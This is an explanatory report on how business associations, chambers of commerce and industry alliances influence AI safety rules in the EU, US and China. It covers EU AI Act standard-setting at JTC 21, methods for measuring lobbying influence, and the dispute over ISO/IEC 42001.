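# Business associations and chambers of commerce in AI governance: do they strengthen or weaken safety rules?

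## What are business associations, and where do they enter AI rule-making?

A business association is a membership body that represents companies collectively, such as a trade association, chamber of commerce or industry alliance. Member companies pay dues, and the association's staff follow proposed rules, write positions on them and present these to officials, legislators, standards committees and sometimes courts. *Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 99 empirical studies, dates the early local chambers of commerce to the 1700s, in cities such as Liverpool and Glasgow. Business associations took up artificial intelligence recently, and they now work on it in Brussels, Washington, Beijing and many US state capitals.

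Much of that work concerns safety requirements, which are duties to assess, test, limit, disclose or oversee an AI system to prevent harm. A law can impose such a duty, a technical standard can spell it out, and companies can take it on voluntarily. The question in this report is whether business associations advance or dilute safety requirements. They advance a requirement when they make it broader, stricter, earlier or easier to enforce, and dilute it when they do the reverse. To judge which has happened, one compares a later version with a baseline text, the earlier draft or proposal. Political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public.

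### Kinds of association

General federations take members from many industries. The US Chamber of Commerce is the largest in the United States. Crenshaw (2026) writes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted on the Chamber's behalf, that it represents more than three million businesses, along with state and local chambers and industry associations. That figure covers businesses whose interests the Chamber undertakes to represent, a broader group than its paying members. The members of BusinessEurope, in Brussels, are national federations such as France's MEDEF and Germany's BDI.

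Technology trade associations are narrower. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has represented communications and technology firms for more than fifty years and has separate operations for Europe, the United Kingdom and the US states. DigitalEurope, also in Brussels, has both large technology companies and national technology associations as members.

A chamber of commerce may also represent foreign firms in a host country. The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union does this for US companies in Brussels, and the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China does it for European companies there.

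China's industry alliances differ from all of these because a state-linked organisation usually sets them up and runs them. Their members are companies and institutes. The main alliance for AI is the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose secretariat is based in a research institute under the industry ministry.

### How an association reaches a position

In a typical association, staff draft a position paper, a committee of member companies amends it, and the board or someone acting for the board approves it. Influence over this process depends on money and votes. Streeck and Hassel (2002), in *Interest group organization*, described associations as basing a firm's dues on its employment or turnover, and its votes on the dues it pays.

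For *Who Governs the Business Association?*, Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) asked the US tax authority for the governing documents of 328 associations and received usable ones for 112. Roughly three in four of these associations gave every regular member the same vote, and about one in ten allotted votes by size or investment. The US Chamber offers people founding a local chamber a choice between one vote per member and votes in proportion to investment, up to ten. The missing documents are not a random selection, so these shares are better evidence of the range of voting rules than of how common each one is.

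Dues are much less equal. Of about a thousand associations with data, 87 per cent charged members different amounts, and associations with bigger budgets had steeper scales. Board members tend to be large firms. A listed company with a board seat had, on average, more than eight times the assets of other companies in its industry. Egerod and colleagues also found that when a company that lobbies joined a board, the association became more likely to lobby too, chiefly where the new member was large and the board's membership seldom changed. The measure records only whether an association lobbies, not what it asks for, so it cannot show whether big members get the policies they want.

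Associations sometimes expel members after a dispute over direction. In December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, a US finance association, restricted membership to two payment networks and banks with at least $25 billion in assets. Thirty-seven firms lost their membership, including the insurer whose chief executive was about to become the association's chairman.

Most associations have to live with their disagreements instead. Streeck and Hassel describe two pressures that make this difficult. Under the "logic of membership", an association must express what its members want, which is easiest when it is small and its members are alike. Under the "logic of influence", it must be worth an official's time, which favours a broad body that can moderate demands, strike a compromise and persuade its members to accept it. A broad body therefore produces a common position that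 looks diluted to any one member. For example, Egerod and colleagues describe how the US Chamber responded to President Kennedy's trade bill in 1962. The board authorised testimony in favour of the bill but left out its aid for firms and workers hurt by imports, and even that position held only until members could vote on it at the next annual meeting.

The obvious division among businesses in AI is between developers, which build models or systems, and deployers, which use them in their own business. A general federation has both as members. When a draft rule requires someone to document an AI system, each side would prefer that the other do it. Members can more easily agree on a later deadline or a lighter duty for everyone. In the Colorado submission, Crenshaw asked that deployers have to name only the source that gave them personal data directly, without being presumed to know where a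 vendor or developer got it. This would reduce deployers' duties without adding to developers' duties, so both kinds of member can support it.

Theory alone does not settle whether associations always end up favoring less regulation. Officials reward moderation with access and recognition, and Streeck and Hassel argue that an association covering a large part of society has a reason for restraint because it bears more of the costs its demands create.

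### What companies gain by speaking through an association

The plainest gain from joining an association is lower cost. Most companies have no lobbying operation. In Egerod and colleagues' data, a listed company without a seat on an association's board had a 7.7 per cent chance of filing a federal lobbying report in a given year. For such a firm, the association may be its only representation in Washington. A successful campaign benefits the whole industry, including firms that paid nothing, so associations also offer services to members. For example, Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, circulated the new dates for the EU's AI rules in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

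Developers also gain legitimacy by working through a federation, which can appear to speak for the whole economy when it makes a request that would look like self-interest from one developer. Governments have reasons to work with associations too. Streeck and Hassel note that governments often lack the technical knowledge to write standards and hand the job to producers' associations, especially for new technologies.

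Buchanan and colleagues conclude that collective political action is almost always more effective than a company acting alone. They cite 2023 figures showing that trade associations accounted for over 66 per cent of lobbying expenses among the twenty biggest US spenders. But more than half of the studies they reviewed concern the United States and almost none concern Asia, so the conclusion applies less reliably to China.

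Associations also make it harder to link a company to an unpopular position. A letter goes out under the association's name, so readers cannot tell which members pressed for which paragraph. Many associations keep their membership lists private. Front groups are the extreme form of this practice. Businesses fund them and present them as independent citizens' campaigns.

None of this binds a large company to its association. Large companies can afford to lobby for themselves and often do, so a company's own statements are useful evidence of whether it agrees with its association.

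### The rules at stake

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act bans practices in the highest level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, and the list of bans now has nine entries. High-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and safety components in transport, must meet the Act's strictest product requirements because of where companies and authorities use them. Limited-risk systems mostly carry duties to inform people, for instance that they are talking to a machine. The large remainder carries almost no new duties.

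The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests and companies may choose to follow. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance another way. How strict the law is in practice therefore depends largely on who writes the standards. For the AI Act, that is JTC 21, a joint technical committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which includes industry experts. The EU also funds four stakeholder organisations to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting. EU documents call them "Annex III organisations" after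 an annex to the EU's standardisation regulation, which is unrelated to the AI Act's Annex III, a list of stand-alone high-risk uses.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and is the first substantive amendment of the Act, according to the National Law Review. The duties for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, also attributes the new dates to the committee's need for time. The delay weakened these safety requirements,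 but the amendment strengthened others by adding a ninth ban, on AI that produces non-consensual sexual imagery or child abuse material.

In the United States, federal agencies make most binding rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. If it does not, a court can strike the rule down, so commenters can also use their comments to prepare for a lawsuit.

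The other American concept is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, which is called "floor" preemption, or it can override the stricter laws too, which is called "ceiling" preemption. A call for one national standard can therefore mean a stronger rule in states that have none or a weaker one in states that have acted. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI framework. According to Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, it told agencies to set up a task force against "onerous" state laws and to withhold funding from states that regulate AI. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group. An executive order does not cancel a state statute by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid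 federal regulation or a court ruling.

China's mandatory national standards bind companies much as regulations do, while recommended ones are binding only if a law or contract refers to them. Ministries issue sector standards for their own industries, and associations may publish standards too. The industry ministry (MIIT) has an AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, with more than 1,000 member organisations. By April 2026 it had issued 23 sector standards and had 261 more under preliminary study or formally proposed, according to *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Another committee, CCSA/TC602, works on drafts that may later become sector standards. Companies also sign voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that no statute requires.

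### Seven points of entry

Associations can try to influence a rule at seven points: agenda-setting, legislation, consultation, standards committees, voluntary codes, implementation and litigation. The order is roughly chronological, though a lawsuit can begin before a law takes effect and officials may consult several times.

Agenda-setting happens before a rule is drafted, when groups compete to define which problem needs solving. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that in August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose members include Google, Apple and Amazon, complained that state lawmakers were driving innovation away. The president's order followed four months later, though the sequence does not prove that lobbying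 produced it.

Once a bill exists, association staff testify, propose amendments and write to legislators. CCIA, for example, runs a state policy centre and publishes its letters and testimony. According to its *State Legislation* page, nearly every US state had an AI bill in 2025.

A consultation is an official invitation to comment on a proposed rule, standard or policy. The European Commission held three rounds on its planned AI law between February 2020 and April 2021, and *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) analyses 857 of the submissions. The paper also suggests that associations with private access to officials may voice their concerns in public as well because, in a new field such as AI, private access does not always lead to influence.

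In standards committees, companies and associations help write the standards. The leading AI example is JTC 21, whose members join mainly through their national standards bodies.

An association can draft voluntary codes for its own members. AIIA did so in December 2024 with AI safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed at the outset. A voluntary code may add to binding rules or be used to argue against them. Buchanan and colleagues describe a case outside AI in which the Mining Association of Canada built up its own sustainability programme while lobbying against regulation of its members' conduct abroad.

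Business associations can also seek changes after a statute passes, when officials turn it into detailed rules. In October 2026 the US Chamber asked Colorado to let its rules on automated decisions bind companies no sooner than twelve months after publication, instead of on 1 January 2027, and to let deployers disclose categories of data sources rather than names. Both requests would weaken the state's interim draft. The Chamber's Crenshaw argued that companies need time to comply, but allowed that the department might lack the power to grant the delay. He also argued that the statute does not require deployers to name their data sources. If he is right, that request would weaken the draft but only return the rules to what the legislature passed.

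As a last resort, associations can sue in their own name or support a member of the industry that does. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026), the trade association NetChoice publicly backed the suit on free-speech grounds. The National Retail Federation itself sued over a New York law that requires retailers to tell customers when they use personal data to set prices. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025 (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge rejects challenge to NY's retail law*). The federation appealed, and EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief in support of the law. The legal position has since become less certain, because a newer decision from the same district court exposes personalised-pricing laws to a free-speech test (Devlin, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets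 Up a First Amendment Test*, 2026).

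## How can anyone tell whether an association strengthened or weakened a rule?

An association's requests and the successive versions of a rule are often public, but the link between them usually isn't. Researchers look for it using four kinds of evidence: participation counts, comparison of drafts, preference attainment (how far the final text moved toward what a group asked for), and tracing influence through documents and interviews. Counts are much easier to collect than evidence from tracing, which is one reason claims about lobbying so often rest on them.

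### Participation counts

In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Counts of the experts on JTC 21 are similar evidence. Such figures show who had access and who paid for it, but not whether the access changed anything, and an industry may lobby hardest when it is losing.

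Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used a language model to match 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to the duties they addressed, then checked what happened to those duties in the final rules. The agency revised 69 per cent of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5 per cent of the others. Within any single rulemaking, however, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Part of the gap seems to arise because heavily contested rules change more throughout. Commenters had addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed duties, and most of the duties the agency revised had drawn no comment.

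### Comparison of drafts

Comparing two versions of a rule shows whether the text changed and in which direction, but the result depends on what the researcher counts as a change. The White House budget office reviews major federal rules before publication and records whether each one changed. Haeder and Yackee (2015) point out in *Influence and the Administrative Process* that this measure counts a moved comma the same as a deleted duty. They instead compared the draft and final texts using plagiarism-detection software.

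Software of this sort measures how much of the wording changed, which is a poor guide to whether the meaning changed. In Fan and Yao's study, a text-similarity program classed 58 of 116 heavily commented duties as reworded but essentially intact. Fan and Yao then compared the old and new text without seeing the program's labels, and asked whether a regulated company would have to behave differently under the new version. By that test, the intact group shrank to 15.

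Leahey argues in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that researchers should compare individual commands, since companies have to obey those and not the document as a whole. He found that only one-third of proposed duties survived, whereas Fan and Yao found that 46 per cent came through unchanged and that the agency dropped fewer than 2 per cent. Some of the difference probably arises because Leahey matches duties by grammatical structure, so a duty that an agency rewrites without altering its function can count as lost.

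The choice of baseline matters as much. The US Chamber's request about data sources in Colorado, for example, would weaken the rule relative to the interim draft but perhaps not relative to the statute behind it. Comparing drafts also misses anything settled before the first one appeared, such as a duty that an association persuaded officials to leave out. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite research that found extensive influence by organised interests before the formal comment stage as well as during it.

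### Preference attainment

Measuring preference attainment means adding the association's request to the comparison. The following example is invented. Suppose that someone rates the strictness of a testing duty from 0 to 10. The draft scores 8, the association wants 2, and the final text scores 5. The text has moved 3 of the 6 points the association wanted:

(8 − 5) / (8 − 2) = 3/6 = 50%

It would be natural to say that the association won half of what it asked for. But suppose that several governments also disliked the draft and would have brought it down to 6 without any help. The association's own effect is then the difference between 6 and 5:

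(6 − 5) / (8 − 2) = 1/6 ≈ 17%

Nobody can observe how strict a rule would have been without the association, because that negotiation never took place. Researchers have to estimate it, and most disputes about influence are about that estimate.

The measure can also understate an association's influence. Suppose legislators had been about to raise the draft from 8 to 9 and the association talked them out of it. Its attainment would be zero, although its effect would again be one point. An association can distort the result by misstating what it wants. If it had asked for 0 while privately content with 2, the same final text of 5 would give it an attainment of 3/8, or 37.5 per cent, making it look less successful than if it had asked for 2.

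Legal duties have no ready-made strictness scores, and a single number would not show that the same edit can make a rule both narrower and easier to enforce. Researchers therefore often make a coarser judgement. In *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, Judge-Lord codes by hand whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it sought.

### Tracing through documents and interviews

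Tracing how a rule's text changed comes closest to showing cause. The researcher collects letters, meeting records, marked-up drafts and officials' explanations, puts them in date order, and interviews the people involved. A clause that first appears in an association's letter and then word for word in the next draft is strong evidence of the association's influence, particularly if nobody else had proposed it.

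The record is seldom complete, and witnesses have their own interests. Association staff want members to believe their dues were well spent, and officials would rather not admit that a lobbyist wrote their text. Even an agency's written acknowledgement of a comment is weak evidence that the comment changed the rule. Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. According to Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their own policy.

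### What research on US comments has found

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It concluded that business commenters, unlike other commenters, influenced the content of final rules. Their influence grew as the business share of the comments rose. Early studies had found little sign that business had an outsized influence on federal rules.

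Fan and Yao's results fit poorly with the idea that agencies simply respond to pressure. If they did, opposition and support should have had different effects, but the EPA revised 62 per cent of duties that drew an opponent and 68 per cent of those that drew a supporter, a gap that chance could explain. Among the heavily commented duties that the EPA changed, 13 of the 70 with mostly organisational commenters were only reworded, compared with 2 of the other 45. This last result is fragile, because Fan and Yao had to guess from submission titles which commenters were organisations, and they could not show that the pattern held within a single rulemaking.

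The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Yackee and Yackee looked at whole rules across agencies, Love at what follows a citation, and Fan and Yao at individual duties in one agency. Together they make it plausible that businesses have an advantage over other commenters, but they do not justify treating a filed comment as a successful one. The process they describe is also changing. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, document how the administration has curtailed public participation in rulemaking over the past year. When an agency skips the comment stage, an association has to influence the rule some other way, which may leave fewer records.

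### Regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He said established companies want strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because these keep competitors out. This process, known as regulatory capture, can therefore make a rule stricter. Later scholars extended the idea to regulation that is too weak. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's argument to AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, which is one reason he opposes new technology statutes.

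Wei and colleagues combine these versions by defining capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad rule that industry had no part in is not capture, and neither is a good rule that industry helped to write.

Both parts are hard to establish. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warned in 2013 that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Officials may have agreed with the industry before it lobbied them, or the industry may have been right about the facts. The public interest is also hard to define. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who named 14 goals for regulating general-purpose AI, and nearly all of them agreed on only one, preventing harm. Whether a particular safety requirement became stronger or weaker is a narrower question, and people who disagree about the public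 interest can still agree on the answer.

In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a more specific mechanism called information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting so much technical material that officials struggle to absorb it. Holm and Goodwin report research in which organised interests filed massive comments that seemed intended to fill the record for later lawsuits. Tran and colleagues found little sign that comments alone produce information capture in federal AI policy, where businesses cited less evidence than other groups did.

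Companies can also influence which evidence exists. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the technology companies facing regulation fund and carry out much AI research. They also argue that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more evidence to delay action. An association's request for more study may be sincere. One way to judge this is to check whether the association also supports duties to report incidents or disclose test results, since these would supply the evidence.

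### The channels that AI companies use

Wei and colleagues studied which outcomes would count as capture in US AI policy and how industry pursues them. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry might influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI policy, and pressed for examples. Two members of the team coded the transcripts independently. The team also checked the answers against press coverage, academic work and other public material.

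The channels that interviewees mentioned most often were:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Defining which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research and supporting sympathetic scholars | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
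| Status | Using technical or social prestige to win deference | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events, ties with journalists | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's concern, and only one raised information overload, the mechanism closest to Wagner's.

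Interviewees identified trade associations as a separate channel of influence. A congressional staffer said they generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two interviewees from European civil society thought large corporations may have more control over an association's decisions than other members do. An expert at a technical research organisation considered "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments tend to defer to it. An association can create the impression of consensus even when its members disagree.

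These counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much policy it changed. Seeing a table of mechanisms may also have prompted interviewees to mention some they would not otherwise have raised. The sample was not random, and Wei and colleagues approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They looked only for harmful corporate influence on US policy, so the study could not have found that industry improved a rule. Most interviewees did not believe capture had already happened, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying it has.

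A newer study covers more cases but has a similar limit. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large global AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage favours visible and controversial lobbying, and a list of methods of influence doesn't show how often they work.

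### When a weaker text is the better rule

A safety requirement can become less strict on paper and still protect people better. Suppose a draft orders developers to "eliminate all foreseeable risks". No developer could comply, and an inspector would have no way to decide whom to penalise. If the final text instead orders developers to test for six listed hazards before release and keep the results, the duty is narrower, but an inspector can check it. An accurate description of the change has to include both effects.

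Many changes that follow comments may be of this kind. Shapiro found in *When Will They Listen?* that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests for clearer language alone succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change a rule's substance succeeded much less often. An association could truthfully report a high success rate even if it had changed very little of what companies must do.

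A strictly worded rule can also have no effect. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how Facebook's platform allowed racially targeted housing advertisements for years, despite existing rules against them, because enforcers neither understood the technology nor had the staff to act. Similarly, how much protection the public lost when the EU postponed its high-risk duties depends on how well authorities could have enforced those duties without the missing standards.

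### Four tests for a claim of influence

A claim that an association strengthened or weakened a safety rule needs a baseline, which should be a named earlier text with a date. It also helps to state what the law would require if the rule failed altogether, because a weakened rule may still be stricter than no rule.

The next step is to find what the association asked for, in a request made under its own name before the rule changed. A public letter may understate what an association wants, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies supporting AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Statements by individual members show whether they share the association's position.

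An analyst needs to compare the rule before and after the change, duty by duty, using Fan and Yao's criterion of whether a company would have to act differently. Scope, strictness, timing and enforceability need separate entries, because a change can strengthen a rule in one of these respects and weaken it in another.

The hardest part is ruling out other explanations for a change. Governments, courts, other lobbies and officials' own second thoughts all alter rules, and Fan and Yao list statutory deadlines and White House review among the forces that probably drive most revisions. Distinctive wording, close timing and testimony from officials can help separate the association's effect from these other causes. A list of everything the association asked for and did not get can also help, because it guards against counting only the successes.

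If a rule changed from its baseline in the direction an association requested, the association got some of what it wanted. Showing that the association caused the change also requires addressing other explanations. In the case of Colorado's rules on automated decisions, the baseline is the state's interim draft and the request is the Chamber's letter of October 2026. If the final rules let deployers disclose categories of data sources rather than names, the Chamber will have got its way on that point. But the department's own lawyers might have read the statute the same way and made the change without the letter.

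## Who writes Europe's AI standards, and has industry weakened them?

The AI Act leaves its technical detail to harmonised standards, as EU product safety law has done since 1985. A company that sells CV-sorting software must legally manage the software's risks, but the Act does not define an acceptable level of risk or bias. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has to settle such questions. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.

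Earlier harmonised standards dealt with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices, but the AI standards must also protect fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, interviewed more than ten people active in AI standard-setting for *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. It concluded that large technology companies push for light standards that are hard to enforce. The Commission responds that the work needs industry's expertise and that it will not endorse a standard that falls short of the Act.

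### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The process begins with a formal request from the Commission, which sent the one for AI to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. In 2025 it replaced that request with a version tied to the adopted Act. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and how they have involved small firms and societal groups. A third European standards body, ETSI, received no AI request. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the reported reason was that US and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

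National standards bodies then choose the experts. A company pays a membership fee to a national body, joins its committee on AI and can ask for a place in the national delegation. A multinational can do this in every country where it has an office, while a small firm can usually do it in only one. Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel costs. Business associations take part too. At least two people on JTC 21 also worked for DigitalEurope.

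JTC 21's five working groups draft the standards. Their members speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. An editor assembles a draft from members' contributions, the others comment on it, and the editor proposes how to settle each comment. Anyone dissatisfied can ask the group to reconsider. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often starts from an empty page and an open call for text. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and so give everyone else their starting point. A standard close to that policy is then cheap for the company to follow.

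Commission officials attend these meetings to explain the Act, but they do not vote or draft. The Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman that seven officials were registered as observers and counsellors, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

When a working group finishes a draft, the Commission checks whether it could qualify as a harmonised standard. The Commission confirmed in November 2025 that it would do this for every standard it had requested, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with a JTC 21 task group. The draft then goes to public enquiry, where anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, even if they don't belong to that body.

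The national bodies also vote on the draft at this stage. It passes only if enough of them support it and those supporters represent enough of the population. Under the ordinary rules, a second ballot called the Formal Vote follows. Each national body takes its position from its own committee on AI, so a company with seats on several national committees can influence several votes.

The Commission makes the final decision. It assesses the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity. EU member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. If the standards fall short, the Commission may write its own "common specifications", though it told the Ombudsman it had no plan to do so yet.

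For earlier laws, the Commission relied on the consultancy EY to assess draft standards. EY works for several industry players and has people on JTC 21, so the Commission is using its own officials to assess the AI standards.

### Two counts of the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added a few from other online sources, and identified 143. Of these, 78 (55 per cent) represented corporations or consultancies, with 54 for corporations and 24 for consultancies. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) came from civil society. The other 29 were outside these groups.

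More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it.

The Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group sent to participants in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded and cautions that the sample may not be representative.

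Much of the gap could come from the word "independent". A self-employed consultant may well choose that label on a questionnaire, but Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies because they need not declare whom they are paid to represent. Moving seven of its 24 consultants into another category would cut the business share to 71 of 143, just under half. Some of the 24 could not plausibly be called independent, since Deloitte and EY each have several people on the committee.

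Self-selection in both samples could widen the gap. LinkedIn turns up people who advertise their committee work, and consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a reason to do so, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias. The questionnaire may have drawn more replies from people outside industry, because the task group behind it exists to widen participation and a trade union representative chairs it. If 74 of the 146 respondents, the smallest possible majority, came from outside industry, and all 49 people who did not reply came from industry, outsiders would make up 74 of the 195 people on the committee, or 38 per cent.

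Both counts could therefore be accurate, each by its own way of counting. The Commission can't settle the matter, because CEN and CENELEC's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Even so, the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written two months before the questionnaire, acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

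Membership lists of national committees are firmer evidence because the national standards bodies publish them, though only a few bodies do. Industry makes up more than half of AFNOR's AI committee, and civil society 4 per cent. The British body BSI, which still takes part in European standard-setting, has 89 members on its AI committee, two of them from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members come from industry. These committees decide how their countries vote, so an industry majority there matters more than one in a working group.

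A headcount also doesn't show how much work each person does. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. That expert is anonymous, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled employees of one company sitting in different national delegations and backing each other's comments.

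Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed, so the post gives no power to change a country's vote. But the head does have a say in forming that position, and an anonymous JTC 21 expert said the way a delegate presents a position can sway other delegates.

### The funded stakeholder organisations

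EU law tries to correct this imbalance by paying four organisations to take part in standard-setting. The Commission gave the Ombudsman their average annual funding, which covers all their standards work and not only AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on operational aspects |
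| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the Inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Follows the work but takes little part in technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the Inclusiveness task group |

None of the four has a vote, and none has an automatic seat in the international committees where many of the texts originate. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system concluded that EU money mostly offsets their costs, but also recorded that long procedures, a lack of standardisation skills and the need to work country by country hold them back. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described collecting feedback while attending meetings as a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit waited nine months for access to documents.

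SBS is the only one of the four that represents companies, and it has the most influential post. It convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act. The convenor judges when the group has reached consensus. A business body therefore leads the drafting of some of Europe's most important AI safety standards, though its members differ from the companies that Corporate Europe Observatory worries about.

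Small firms cannot place staff in several national delegations. Shrishak argued that international standards mainly serve companies that sell in many jurisdictions, so small firms also have less to gain from copying them. SBS and ETUC jointly proposed the Inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. The post does not by itself show whether SBS has made the drafts stricter or lighter.

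### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented argument over the standards' content concerns Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and a Microsoft employee had edited it. According to an anonymous expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21, large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use it for Article 17.

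ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a lender's credit-scoring software might wrongly reject some applicants. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the lender could weigh the cost of fixing the software against lost business and possible fines, and might decide to leave the errors in place. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the rejected applicants counts regardless of what it costs the lender. The anonymous expert said that the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

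The Commission ruled the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, finding "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their approaches to risk and the purposes of their management systems. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from it elsewhere, to produce a separate standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC also proposed adopting ISO/IEC 42001 itself as an ordinary European standard, which would carry no presumption of conformity under the Act.

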